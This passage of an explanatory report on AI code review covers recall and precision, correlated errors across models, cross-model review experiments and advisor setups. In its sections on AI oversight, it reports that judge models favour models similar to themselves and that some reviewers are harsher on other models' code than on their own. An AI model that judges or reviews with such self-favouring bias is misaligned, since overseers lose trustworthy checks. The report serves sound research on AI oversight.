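Using the adjudicated rates, a verdict-only review rejects 99.0% of buggy submissions and 3.7% of correct ones. If 10 of 100 submissions are buggy, it rejects on average 9.9 buggy submissions and 3.3 correct ones, so 75% of the submissions it rejects are buggy (9.9 ÷ 13.2). If only one of the 100 is buggy, it rejects on average 0.99 buggy submissions and 3.7 correct ones, and that share falls to 21%.

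| Buggy submissions per 100 | Review | Buggy ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Verdict only | 9.9 | 3.3 | 75% |
| 10 | Explain and fix | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% |
| 1 | Verdict only | 0.99 | 3.7 | 21% |
| 1 | Explain and fix | 0.99 | 5.8 | 15% |

With the verdict-only prompt, half of all rejections are wrong when 3.6% of submissions are buggy; with the fullest prompt, this happens when 5.6% are buggy. If only 1% of submissions were buggy, a reviewer with the same recall could wrongly reject only about one in 900 correct programs for 90% of its rejections to be right.

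Such a reviewer can still be useful despite its low precision. If one in 100 submissions has a bug, a person would have to check about five rejected programs instead of all 100, and the bug would almost certainly be among them. But a reviewer that automatically blocks whatever it rejects would be a nuisance, since about four of those five programs are fine.

### Whole pull requests

Each program in these experiments is a single short function with a written requirement, but most pull requests are larger and less clearly specified. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The bugs come from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in open-source Python projects.

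An LLM judge sorts each of the reviewer's comments into one of three groups. A bug hit identifies the known bug, a valid suggestion makes some other reasonable point, and noise is wrong or irrelevant. From these counts come two measures:

usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments

signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ noise

The usefulness rate and the signal-to-noise ratio contain the same information. If the usefulness rate is U, the ratio is U ÷ (1 − U), so raising the rate from 80% to 90% raises the ratio from 4 to 9.

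Two models reviewed the pull requests either in a single pass or with repeated self-review, in which the model looked again for bugs it had missed:

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Usefulness | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 27.0% | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.11 |
| GPT-5.2, self-review | 32.8% | 5.1% | 66.1% | 1.95 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 18.4% | 3.5% | 74.3% | 2.89 |
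| GPT-5-mini, self-review | 27.6% | 3.2% | 47.7% | 0.91 |

Precision is very low because only one known bug per pull request counts, so a comment about any other real bug lowers it. The usefulness measure avoids this problem but depends heavily on the judge.

These March results suggested that self-review finds more bugs but also produces more noise. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the team's November update, found instead that self-review improved both recall and usefulness for all four models tested. With the same judge as in March, GPT-5.2's usefulness rose from 81.7% to 89.5%. The trade-off may therefore have come from details of the earlier set-up.

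The update also shows that the usefulness rate is unreliable. One judge put it at 95.5% for GPT-5-mini's comments, while another put it at 36.6% for the same comments. Three experienced developers who sorted 60 comments into groups also disagreed, with any two choosing the same group for between 48% and 75% of the comments. A reviewer can also have a high usefulness rate and miss most bugs, as Google's Gemini Code Assist did when it averaged 78.0% for usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known bugs.

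The best reviewers in the update found about a third of the bugs, compared with 99% in Farrag's short programs. Part of this gap comes from older models that saw only the diff and had no tools. Planted bugs may also be easier to find than real ones. On the same 42 hardware designs, Mahmud's reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones.

CR-Bench can't measure how often reviewers reject correct code, because all its pull requests contain a known bug. Reviewers could wrongly reject whole pull requests much more often than short programs, since there is more code to object to. If a reviewer had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to each function, independently of the others, it would raise at least one false objection to about 40% of correct changes to ten functions.

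### Vendors' own benchmarks

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish their own comparisons, in which they tend to rank their own product first. Jai (2026) surveyed these comparisons in February in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, written for DeepSource, which also sells a reviewer and publishes its own benchmark. Greptile used 50 pull requests, each with one real bug. Qodo had a language model plant 580 problems in 100 pull requests, and Macroscope used 118 bugs from 45 projects. Some vendors report recall and others F1, so their scores can't be compared.

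Greptile reported that its product found 82% of the 50 bugs in its test. When its competitor Augment Code ran a test on the same five projects, with what it called an expanded and corrected set of bugs, Greptile scored 45% and Augment came first. Greptile's 82% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Such results don't require cheating, because a company that decides which bugs count and how to score a partial match will probably choose rules that suit its own product.

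A benchmark labelled "independent" may not be impartial either. Tenki's *AI Code Review Benchmark 2026* (2026) uses the label for a test in which Tenki's own product came first, finding 84 of 122 bugs.

Martian, a company that doesn't sell any of the products it ranks, publishes a benchmark based on how developers responded to reviews. CodeRabbit came first in March, as Nakatsugawa (2026) reported in *CodeRabbitが、初の独立系AIコードレビューベンチマークで首位を獲得* on CodeRabbit's own site. Qodo, a CodeRabbit competitor, points out that Martian itself says its list of known bugs is incomplete and that nobody has formally checked its LLM judges against human reviewers.

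## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Different models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent, which limits what a second AI reviewer can add to the first. Researchers found the same pattern among human programmers in a 1980s experiment, and others have since repeated that experiment with coding agents.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

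In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. By 1986, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its flaps. The hoped-for gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested that year in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

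In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with the others. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

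Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as if their failures had been independent. For example, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 tests, when independent failures would have coincided on about two (2,297 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000).

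About half of the faults involved more than one program. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, several students tested for an angle of zero degrees but forgot 180. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students objected. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own six-version experiment had produced hardly any identical faults.

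Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They added that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether the failures were independent, even though two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

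The best answer to the critics was a replication, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics produced 20 versions using a method close to the critics' own and reached the same conclusion as the original experiment.

Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations that assume versions fail independently could overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify that assumption for the most critical systems. American aviation rules allow such a system about one failure per billion hours of operation, or more than 100,000 years.

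### Coding agents on the same task

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), using 23 models in five harnesses and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
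| Failures of the worst version, per million tests | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' joint failures were 3.7 times the number expected if versions failed independently, compared with ten times for the students. The lower ratio doesn't mean that agents are more independent, because one very unreliable version accounts for most of the 115 expected joint failures. The 17 Rust versions had 419 joint failures, compared with five expected under independence.

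Most of the failing versions made the same geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Of the 158 pairs of failing versions from different harnesses, 87 (55%) failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 65% of pairs from the same harness, so changing the harness and model made identical failures only slightly less common.

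Even so, voting reduced failures from an average of 387 tests for single versions to 131 for majority votes of three versions. More than half of the versions never failed, so they often outvoted a faulty one.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 27% when one model wrote all three programs and 44% when at least two models wrote them. Varying the prompt made little difference. No combination beat the best single model, which solved 98% of the problems for which its program had passed a few basic tests.

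They also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that programs can fail in different ways for the same reason. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had relied on overall figures, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Two reviewers with the same misunderstanding might also report problems that look different.

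### When both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer.

If two models each pick at random among the wrong answers to a question with k options, the chance that they pick the same one is 1 ÷ (k − 1). Questions on the Helm leaderboard have four options, so the chance is one in three. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, and the average chance there is 12.7%.

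| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Observed agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Added agreement if both models have the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

The last two rows come from a statistical model that estimates each effect while holding the others constant. On Helm, accuracy had a far larger effect than a shared developer, so two strong models from rival companies may be more alike than two weak ones from the same company. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

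Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of how well models understand proverbs, reports that models that get an item wrong tend to choose the same wrong option. If three-quarters of all wrong answers to a four-option question fall on one tempting option and the rest are split evenly, two models that are both wrong will agree 59% of the time even if they choose independently (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). That is almost exactly the 60% on Helm, which may therefore reflect the questions as much as the models.

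The measure also leaves out how often both models get the same question wrong. For code review, that rate matters more, because a bug gets through whenever both reviewers miss it, whatever else they report.

### Similarity beyond chance, and lenient judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure that covers right and wrong answers together. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It then divides by the most that could remain:

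similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. It uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a confident answer counts for more than a near-guess. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, then

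chance agreement = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1)

Two independent models with p = 0.8 and four options would be expected to agree about 65% of the time (0.64 + 0.013 = 0.653). If the two models agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.8 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A similarity of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and 1 means they are identical.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for the judged models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For instance, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

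This can happen without any preference for familiar writing. Kim and colleagues got a similar effect by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others. When the judge and another model share a wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Models weaker than the judge therefore scored too high, especially those from the same developer, and stronger ones scored too low. Similarly, an AI reviewer could accept a bug if it shares the misconception of the model that wrote the code.

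Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers.

### The newest tests

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of AI would make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, they describe a September comparison of three ordinary language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. All four models marked essays, dialogues and other work against lists of criteria.

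The researchers selected 84 of Jev's most confident errors, and the language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these. If the errors were independent, the researchers would have expected 50.3%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer on comparable items. In October they added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, and the language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

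These percentages probably overstate how alike the models are, because "error" here means disagreement with human raters. Of Jev's 84 errors, 72 were on items that several people had rated, and those people had disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The excess was also smaller over all of Jev's errors, at 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the dataset.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (November 2026), Gorbett, Shaham and Jana gave 15 open models the same claims and compared their yes-or-no answers with those of probes, simple classifiers trained to detect truth from the numbers inside each model. They used probes because a model's internal signals might distinguish true from false even when its answer doesn't, and two models might reach the same wrong answer by different routes.

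Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by probes, which read the models' internal signals. The researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted claims equally often. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 against 0.25), and the errors of a second type of probe were clearly more correlated.

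Pairing models from different families lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them). The earlier formula for two reviewers' joint misses explains why. Among families with several models, the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% within families to 3.8% across them, but the part that would remain if errors were independent was about the same (4.9% and 5.1%). With the second type of probe, cross-family pairs did no better than same-family pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team would learn more by testing the exact pair it plans to use than by looking at who made the models.

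Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.59. For n models with correlation ρ, the number of independent estimates that would be equally useful is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

For 30 models, this comes to 1.65.

### Hard questions, shared training or bad labels

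Littlewood and colleagues proved that differences in difficulty are enough to make separate reviewers miss the same faults. The students in the 1986 study made the same mistakes even though they had not all learned from the same huge collection of text, and they gave similar answers when asked which parts were hardest. But difficulty doesn't seem to explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes, because Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

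The second possible explanation is shared training data, as the extra agreement between models with the same developer or architecture suggests. Models can also be trained on one another's output. The Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model to label some of its examples, and a related model was one of the three judges that repeated the Decider's errors. But in the study of numerical estimates, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. That could mean that all the models had learned from much the same text, or that training had little to do with their similarity.

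Faulty or ambiguous labels can make models seem to share mistakes they didn't make. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong, as happened with the mislabelled programs that AI reviewers had rightly rejected. This effect grows as models improve. Suppose 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and two models err independently and at random. If both are 60% accurate, they will give the same answer on 36% of the questions they are both marked wrong on, close to the 33% expected by chance. If both are 95% accurate, that figure rises to about 89%, because nearly all of those questions have a wrong key.

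This could explain part of the trend towards more similar errors among stronger models. Nogueira and colleagues ran programs and checked the results against human-written solutions, and found instead that stronger models failed less like other models. Their models and tasks also differed, so their result is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Bad labels can't explain all the shared errors, however. In the study of numerical estimates, 5.5% of the answers in the key looked doubtful, and removing them barely changed the models' shared error. Gorbett and colleagues found strongly correlated errors even on simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes. They also found some shared errors without using labels. If two models each accept both the claim that 61 is less than 72 and the opposite claim, they must both be wrong about the same claim.

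To find out why models make the same mistakes in code review, researchers could give several models and experienced human reviewers new programs whose bugs they have confirmed by running the code, which would remove most doubt about the labels. If the bugs that all the models miss are mostly ones that people also overlook, difficulty is the likely cause, but if people find those bugs easily, shared training becomes the leading explanation.

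Confirming that suspicion would require pairs of models that differ only in how much training data they share. Goel and colleagues consider it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable. To test judges more cheaply, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving untrained people the same instructions. If those people make the same mistakes as the models, the instructions probably left something out.

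### From fixed questions to running code

Most of the evidence about models' judgement comes from multiple-choice questions or fixed claims, but a code reviewer has no list of answers to choose from. Two reviewers can miss the same bug and report different things, so the number of bugs they both miss is a better measure of shared mistakes than how often they agree on a wrong answer. SecPRBench, for example, had 23 flaws that all eight models missed. Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when a model judges another model's work than when both judge a fixed claim.

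A code reviewer can also run the program, whereas the models Gorbett and colleagues tested had to answer at once, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. An agent with the wrong idea about circles could run the program on three points nearly in line and find that a much smaller circle contains them. The result doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions, so running the program can correct a mistake that every model shares.

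But the agent has to think of trying those points and know what the right result would be. The agents that repeated the 1986 experiment could run code and had 15 examples with correct results, yet many still chose the wrong circle. The million random tests exposed the mistake because the researchers had a reference program to compare with, which a reviewer of new code rarely has.

Tests written by a second agent may not help much if that agent shares the first one's misconception. Knight and Leveson's reply cites an experiment with eight versions of a program in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They thought this made sense because people who write tests are prone to the same mistakes as people who write programs.

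## Claude and Codex reviewing each other's programs

In July 2026, Xiang and colleagues reported that a review by Claude made Codex's programs much better, while a review by Codex made Claude's programs worse. Claude working alone did at least as well as any pair.

### Six arrangements of writer and reviewer

The experiment used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5, running in Codex CLI, each wrote a Python program for every problem. Each model then reviewed both sets of drafts in a fresh session. The reviewer had to look for bugs without running the code and return a final program, which could be the unchanged draft. That program was scored on the hidden tests, so the results measure the effect of review on the code, not the quality of the reviewer's comments.

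| Writer | Reviewer | Programs passed (of 116) | Pass rate | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | 91.4% | $0.226 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 91.4% | $0.389 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 96 | 82.8% | $0.382 | 118 s |
| Codex | None | 83 | 71.6% | $0.190 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 98 | 84.5% | $0.312 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 104 | 89.7% | $0.443 | 112 s |

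Both gains for Codex's drafts were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The loss for Claude's drafts was also significant, but with one fewer broken program it would probably have missed the usual threshold.

### Drafts fixed and drafts broken

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | +21 |
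| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | +15 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 0 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | −10 |

Claude left its reviewers little to fix and a lot to break. If w is the share of drafts that are already correct, f the share of failing drafts that the reviewer fixes and b the share of correct drafts that it breaks, a review helps on balance only if

f·(1 − w) > b·w

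When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed 30% of the failing ones (f) and broke about 12% of the working ones (b). At those rates, review raises the number of correct programs only if the writer gets fewer than about 71% right on its own, and Claude got 91.4% right. The break-even point is rough because the 30% comes from only ten failing drafts, but it shows why a reviewer that helps a weak writer can make a strong writer's programs worse.

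Xiang and colleagues read some of the changed programs. In one, Codex replaced Claude's working method for a moving median with a different data structure, and the new version failed. In another, Codex deleted a range check that had protected an edge case in its own draft. The helpful reviews they describe mostly repaired one part and kept the rest, as when Codex restored some values that its own draft had lost. This difference is only an impression, because they didn't measure how much the reviewers rewrote. The prompt may have encouraged rewriting, since reviewers had to return a complete program every time and had no separate step for deciding whether to change anything.

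### Finding faults or solving the problem again

The final pass rate depended more on the reviewer than on the draft. Programs that Claude reviewed had final pass rates of 91.4% and 89.7%, and those that Codex reviewed had 82.8% and 84.5%. Codex did no better with Claude's drafts than with its own, even though nine-tenths of Claude's were already correct. This is consistent with the reviewer largely solving the problem again and paying little attention to the draft.

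That would easily explain Claude's results, since Claude scores 91.4% without a draft. It doesn't fully explain Codex's results. Codex scores only 71.6% when it writes from scratch, so something about reviewing must have helped it.

The review prompt itself may be enough. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, compared ordinary review with two controls. In one, the reviewer got only the problem and solved it directly. In the other, it got the review prompt with an empty draft, a stub of valid code that did nothing. These are the pass rates on 1,054 LiveCodeBench problems:

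| Writer, then reviewer | Writer's draft | Reviewer with no draft | Reviewer with empty draft | Reviewer with real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite, then GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 61.1% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Gemini Flash | 28.5% | 43.1% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, then Gemini Flash Lite | 59.5% | 52.2% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini Flash, then GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 28.2% | 26.5% | 51.6% |

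In the first two rows, the stronger model reviews the weaker one's work. The pass rate rose from 50.6% to 83.9% with GPT-5-mini as reviewer, but GPT-5-mini did slightly better with nothing to review, so the rise isn't good evidence that it found many bugs. In the last two rows, the weaker model reviews, and the real draft helped. GPT-4o-mini improved on the stronger model's drafts, so a weaker reviewer doesn't always do harm.

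An empty stub raised Gemini Flash's pass rate by 43 points, even though it contains no solution. Ning and colleagues suggest that the stub prompts the model to write a complete program that handles input and output properly. If so, many of the direct answers failed because of their form, not their reasoning. In at least one of the 26 fixes in the Claude and Codex experiment, Claude also corrected only the form, by removing formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading Codex's code. Xiang and colleagues don't say how many of the other 25 were similar.

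The experiment lacked the main test needed to tell the two explanations apart, which is a condition with an empty draft. If Codex scored about 84% with an empty draft, its gain from self-review would not come from finding faults in its drafts. If it stayed near 72%, the drafts must have helped. Comparing each final program with its draft would also be useful, because a reviewer that has found a fault can often fix it in a few lines, while one that has solved the problem again tends to return a different program.

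### Paying for a second model

Codex with Claude as reviewer was the best mixed pair, but it cost almost twice as much per problem as Claude alone and got two fewer programs right. A second model is therefore hard to justify here for anyone who can choose which model writes the code.

If a team has to start from Codex's drafts, each additional correct program costs about $0.95 when Codex reviews its own work and $1.40 when Claude reviews it, according to Xiang and colleagues. Using Claude instead of Codex as the reviewer produced six more correct programs, at about $2.50 each. Having Claude write the programs from the start was far cheaper. It produced 23 more correct programs than Codex, for about $4 in total, or 18 cents each.

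### One pass over contest problems

The experiment doesn't establish that one mixed order is better than the other. The two orders had different outcomes on 18 of the 116 problems, of which Claude reviewing Codex passed 13 and Codex reviewing Claude passed five. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence that Claude's review helps Codex's drafts is much stronger.

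Contest problems, like Farrag's short programs, come with a written specification, and a reviewer doesn't have to work out how a change affects the rest of a project. Each draft got one review, and the sample includes only problems for which all six arrangements produced a usable program.

The models are out of date too. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and its successors. The result depends heavily on how good the writer and reviewer are, so the same order may no longer work best.

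*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports a small trial on a real codebase in which Claude and Codex reviewed each other's finished answers to 20 engineering questions, such as where a bug was or which tests were missing. The reviewer could comment but not change anything. Claude's reviews raised an important point about two of Codex's ten answers, and Codex's reviews did so for six of Claude's ten. Xu and Chen don't rank the models, because the two directions used different questions, a single Claude model judged which points were important, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

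They also found a fault in their own software that any team using a second model as a reviewer could run into. If the reviewer received only part of the answer and reported no problems, the software recorded the review as complete.

### Reviewers that can run code

OpenAI says access to the whole project and the ability to run code improved the recall and precision of a reviewer it trained. But in a large November experiment with newer models, being able to run tests was not enough.

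Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review changes that the same ten models had made to real Python projects. For each author they collected 109 pairs, each with a wrong and a correct version of the same change. The reviewers weren't told who had written the code. They could write and run their own tests, and they had to accept or reject each version without rewriting it. These are five of the ten reviewers:

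| Reviewer | Wrong versions accepted | Correct versions rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |

Across all ten models, 53% of the verdicts were right, barely better than guessing. The reviewers ran tests in nearly every review, but the wrong version failed those tests and the correct one passed in only 2% to 13% of pairs. The task was harder than the contest problems in that the author had already tested each wrong version and handed it in as finished, so most of the easily found faults were probably gone.

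The three OpenAI reviewers were much harsher on other models' code than on their own. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong versions and 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct versions and 45% to 61% of other models'. Because they objected more to other models' code even when it was correct, their results on wrong versions are not a clear argument for cross-model review. Codex showed a similar tendency in the earlier experiment, where it broke 12% of Claude's correct drafts and 7% of its own.

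Cuadron and Gupta tested how much harm wrong objections do by telling two OpenAI models that some of their correct changes, chosen at random, had failed verification. The models could run code while looking for the supposed fault, and their work still passed afterwards about 98% of the time. Both models were newer than the Codex model that had broken 12% of Claude's drafts, so testing may not account for the whole difference. The result is still a good reason to send objections back to an agent that can run the code, and not to let a reviewer that can't run it submit the final version.

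### A second opinion during the work

GitHub's Copilot uses a second model in roughly that way, as a reviewer called Rubber Duck. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the reviewer can read the project but can't edit files, and the main agent decides what to do with its advice. The main agent may consult it after making a plan, during a complicated change or after writing tests. Reviewing the plan can catch a bad design before any code is written.

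GitHub tested this on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems from real projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the work, with GPT-5.4 as its critic. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The announcement doesn't give the overall scores, so the actual gain is unknown. If Sonnet and Opus were four points apart, the gain would be about three points. GitHub reports that the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone on problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps.

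The critic did find real faults. In one case, three files still read a stored value that the new code no longer wrote, which would have silently broken the email confirmation page. This kind of fault can't occur in a contest problem because there is only one file.

In this test, an OpenAI model reviewed Claude's work, as in the contest experiment, where that order did harm. This time, the writer was a smaller Claude model that could run code and ignore bad advice. GitHub's announcement doesn't include a test of Sonnet reviewing its own work or give GPT-5.4's score alone. The gain may therefore come from a second review by any model, or from GPT-5.4 being better at the hard problems. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude critic for GPT sessions but published no results with it.

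Anthropic offers something similar with two of its own models, described in *The advisor strategy* (2026). Sonnet 4.6 does the work and calls on Opus 4.6 for guidance when it gets stuck. Opus reads the work so far and returns a short plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens, which costs far less than having it write a whole program. On 300 problems from SWE-bench Multilingual, the pair solved about eight more than Sonnet alone (2.7 percentage points) and cost 11.9% less per task.

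Adding a more expensive model surprisingly made the work cheaper, perhaps partly because of the test settings. Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, which adds to the cost, while Sonnet with the advisor ran without it and with a system prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. The test therefore doesn't isolate the advisor's effect. Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, covers newer models and tells customers to test the arrangement on their own work, because the results depend on the task.

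## A second review by the same model or by another: an experiment with 900 reviews

A second AI review can come from a new session of the same model or from a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two options in October. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have beaten two Claude reviews only because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer.

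### Thirty items and ten kinds of review

The experiment reuses the 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6 from Song's earlier comparison of old and new sessions. Ten are Python code, ten are tutorials and ten are presentation scripts, all with Korean text. Each item contains five planted errors of different types, such as a wrong fact, an internal contradiction or an omission. In one of Song's examples, a function that counts business days skips Sundays but not Saturdays. In another, a login tutorial signs two kinds of token with the same secret key when each should have its own.

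The experiment includes ten kinds of review, each covering all 30 items three times, for a total of 900 reviews. Claude itself carried out four kinds, which are the 360 reviews from the earlier study. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash carried out the other six, each reviewing the items both with and without the original request.

A program matches findings to planted errors by awarding points for the right line, the right error type and keywords shared with the error's description. Naming the exact line earns enough points for a match on its own, so a reviewer can get credit for a wrong diagnosis, which SecPRBench would count as a miss. Reporting a real fault that nobody planted counts as a false alarm.

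### One review at a time

| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Item and request | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Item only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Item only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, fresh session | Item only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, original session | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Item only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
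| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Item and request | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Item and request | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Item and request | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second review in original session | Conversation and first review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

GPT-5.4's best F1 was 3.7 points above Claude's in a fresh session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the reviews by other models differed significantly from Claude's fresh-session review. This doesn't show that the reviews are equally good, because an experiment with 30 items can miss a moderate difference. Despite the similar F1 scores, GPT-5.4 found nearly 40% of the errors and Claude 27%, but a larger share of Claude's findings were correct.

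The ranking depends heavily on the type of work:

| F1 | Code | Tutorials | Presentation scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fresh session, item only | 40.7% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.4, item and request | 37.2% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4, item only | 29.8% | 40.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, item only | 23.4% | 38.1% | 25.6% |

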